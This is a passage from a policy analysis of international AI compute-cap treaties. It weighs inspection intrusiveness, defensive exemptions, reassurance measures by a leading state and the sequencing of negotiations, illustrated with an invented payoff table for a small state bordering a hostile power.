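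Access to AI in peacetime protects a country in a war only if the systems also help with defence. Offering this access is therefore most persuasive to states that are already fairly safe.

### Checks that reveal little else

Better checks raise q, but they can also raise s. The draft by Scher and colleagues would put inspectors, cameras and power meters at data centres. Technicians could rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match, or connect chips with cables that are fast enough for using a model but too slow for training one. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners. A member could face at most 20 surprise inspections a year, by inspectors it had approved.

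These measures address part of Coe and Vaynman's inspection problem. But the draft requires anyone planning a medium-sized training run to submit all the code and training data, and inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in person. The technical body would pass everything it learned to those two governments unfiltered, so Taiwan, Japan or India would have to show sensitive work to China.

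Threatened states would be safer if the inspectors came from countries they trust and reported only whether a site had kept to the limit. China would then have to rely on inspectors it did not choose, so its own doubts about compliance would grow. Automated yes-or-no checks could help both sides, but Scher and colleagues did not think current technology was secure enough to replace inspectors.

The draft's provisions on force could also deter a threatened state from joining. They would let a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort, but not use this as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. But the council that reviews such attacks acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A state that feared one of them might conclude that joining had raised its chance of being attacked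 (t).

### What 128 arms control agreements show about oversight

Two 2026 analyses from Uppsala University used the same database of 128 arms control agreements. One of them, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, found that nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight, not even self-reporting by members. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Many governments have therefore accepted limits without a formal way to check them, though some may have relied on satellites and spies, or cared little about the weapon.

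Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, in *Signed but Not Sealed*, looked at states that signed an agreement but did not ratify it. Agreements with more demanding verification had slightly fewer of these unratified signatures, though the link was too weak to rule out chance. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants strong verification in an AI treaty.

It does not show that strong checks are harmless. Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured strictness by counting verification mechanisms, so an agreement with three mild checks would count as stricter than one with a single very intrusive inspection. A state that feared inspection might never sign, and would then not appear among the unratified signatures. Negotiators may have dropped the most intrusive proposals before any state was asked to sign. Some of the figures are also out of date. A note to the article puts the Arms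 Trade Treaty's unratified signatures at 25, not 33.

### How could a leading state reassure the others?

Even a perfectly verified cap might leave one country ahead, and others could fear how it would use its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They were concerned that a frightened adversary might attack first. Successful reassurance would lower t, so a threatened state would need less protection from the other terms.

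Promises are unlikely to be enough. A leader who means well today may be replaced, or may behave differently after gaining overwhelming power. Breaking a promise normally damages a country's reputation, but a country that could dominate all the others might not care about that.

Spending a fortune in advance on a gesture of goodwill does not solve this either, because an adversary could not tell whether the government making the gesture was peaceful or aggressive. A peaceful United States might pay to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would have even more reason to pay, because peace would give it time to build the AI it planned to use.

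Patell and Guest thought a loss would work better if the United States suffered it only when it broke its promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them over the internet. If it attacked, the host country could seize or destroy them. But the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than the attack, and the United States might be able to take them back by force.

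They also considered weapons that can be used only for defence. A missile that disables itself when it enters another country's airspace needs only location data, but a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect whether an attack has happened, and either side might try to fool it. A third possibility is an automatic penalty, such as shutting down military data centres if their owner strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a broadly similar rule, under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

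An adversary is easier to reassure if it is uncertain whether it will be dominated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking now would do it 10 units of harm and being dominated later would do it 50. It then gains from attacking only if it puts the chance of domination above 20%. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance that AI can give a country the power to dominate others, a 60% chance that the United States would get there first, and an 80% chance that the United States would abuse the power. Multiplied together, these give 24%, so it attacks. A measure could prevent the attack without proving the United States harmless, since reducing the last figure to 60% would lower the total to 18%.

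Patell and Guest admitted that the United States is very unlikely to accept the strongest of these measures today. They also wrote only about American restraint, but a country that borders Russia or China needs reassurance from that neighbour. Nothing suggests that either government would be more willing than the United States to put its chips or weapons under someone else's control.

### A compute cap offered to a small state

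A hypothetical small state borders a hostile major power. A group of countries invites it to accept a cap of 10²⁴ operations on any one training run, but it had planned to train a model above that cap to coordinate its drones and protect its networks. The numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

The chance of war (t) is 0.2. Without the larger model, the small state would lose 6 (c) in a war. It would gain 9 (d) if the neighbour were also held to the cap. The last column of the table gives the total value of joining.

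| Terms on offer | q | c | d | h | s | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour outside | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Neighbour signs, weak checks | 0.4 | 6 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.18 |
| Neighbour inside, strong checks | 0.8 | 6 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| The same, with a defensive exemption | 0.8 | 3 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| The same, but the neighbour's inspectors see everything | 0.8 | 3 | 7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.08 |
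| Neighbour outside, with the exemption and generous access to AI | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The small state refuses to join if its neighbour stays outside the agreement. The neighbour's signature alone doesn't change this, because the small state expects cheating. Strong checks make the cap worth accepting, even though they are more intrusive. Adding the exemption for defence makes the agreement more attractive, because it halves what the small state gives up and only modestly reduces what it gains from the limit on its neighbour.

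The exemption has to stay narrow, because if the neighbour used it to train powerful attacking systems, d might fall from 7 to 3, and the value would drop from 0.52 to −0.12. Letting the neighbour's own inspectors see everything would also be enough to make the threatened state refuse.

In the last row, the small state joins although its neighbour has not. The exemption lets it keep most of its defences, and access to other countries' AI compensates for those it gives up. This works only while war is fairly unlikely. At a 0.4 chance of war, the value of that offer falls to −0.30, while the value of the offer that combines the neighbour's membership, strong checks and the exemption rises to 1.04. Rewards can therefore bring in a moderately worried state, but a badly frightened one needs the agreement to limit its enemy too.

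### Start with willing states or with the main rivals?

Wan and colleagues favoured starting with willing states, at least for autonomous weapons. They pointed to the cluster munitions talks, which began outside the CCW in 2007. The participants agreed on a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no single state could block the result, and included campaign groups. Wan and colleagues accepted that the largest military powers would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, but they expected its standards to spread.

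A threatened state would get little protection from such a treaty at first. Its rival would be outside, as in the first row of the table, and a standard that spreads over twenty years would do little against an invasion next year. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions despite the ban. A coalition's treaty could still attract states near a hostile power if their duties applied only if the rival joined, or if it let them keep the weapons they most need.

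For frontier AI, the case for starting with the main rivals is stronger. CNAS found that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to agree, and most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. A coalition without either country would slow frontier AI very little, unless it included the countries that supply chips and the machines to make them.

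Scher and colleagues suggested building up to their treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would accept a cap only after testing the checks. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Other countries could meanwhile test inspection methods at their own data centres, where mistakes would be less dangerous.

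Starting with two powers disadvantages every other state. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are at first the only members of the council, and amendments take effect for all parties once the council agrees. A country that feared one of them would be accepting limits that its enemy could help rewrite. Risse suspected that this kind of influence makes a major power's weaker rivals warier of arms control. Negotiators could give smaller states seats on the council, or let them reject amendments that tighten their own limits. Either change would make the treaty slower to adapt as AI advances, but without one of them the most threatened states would have good reason to stay out.
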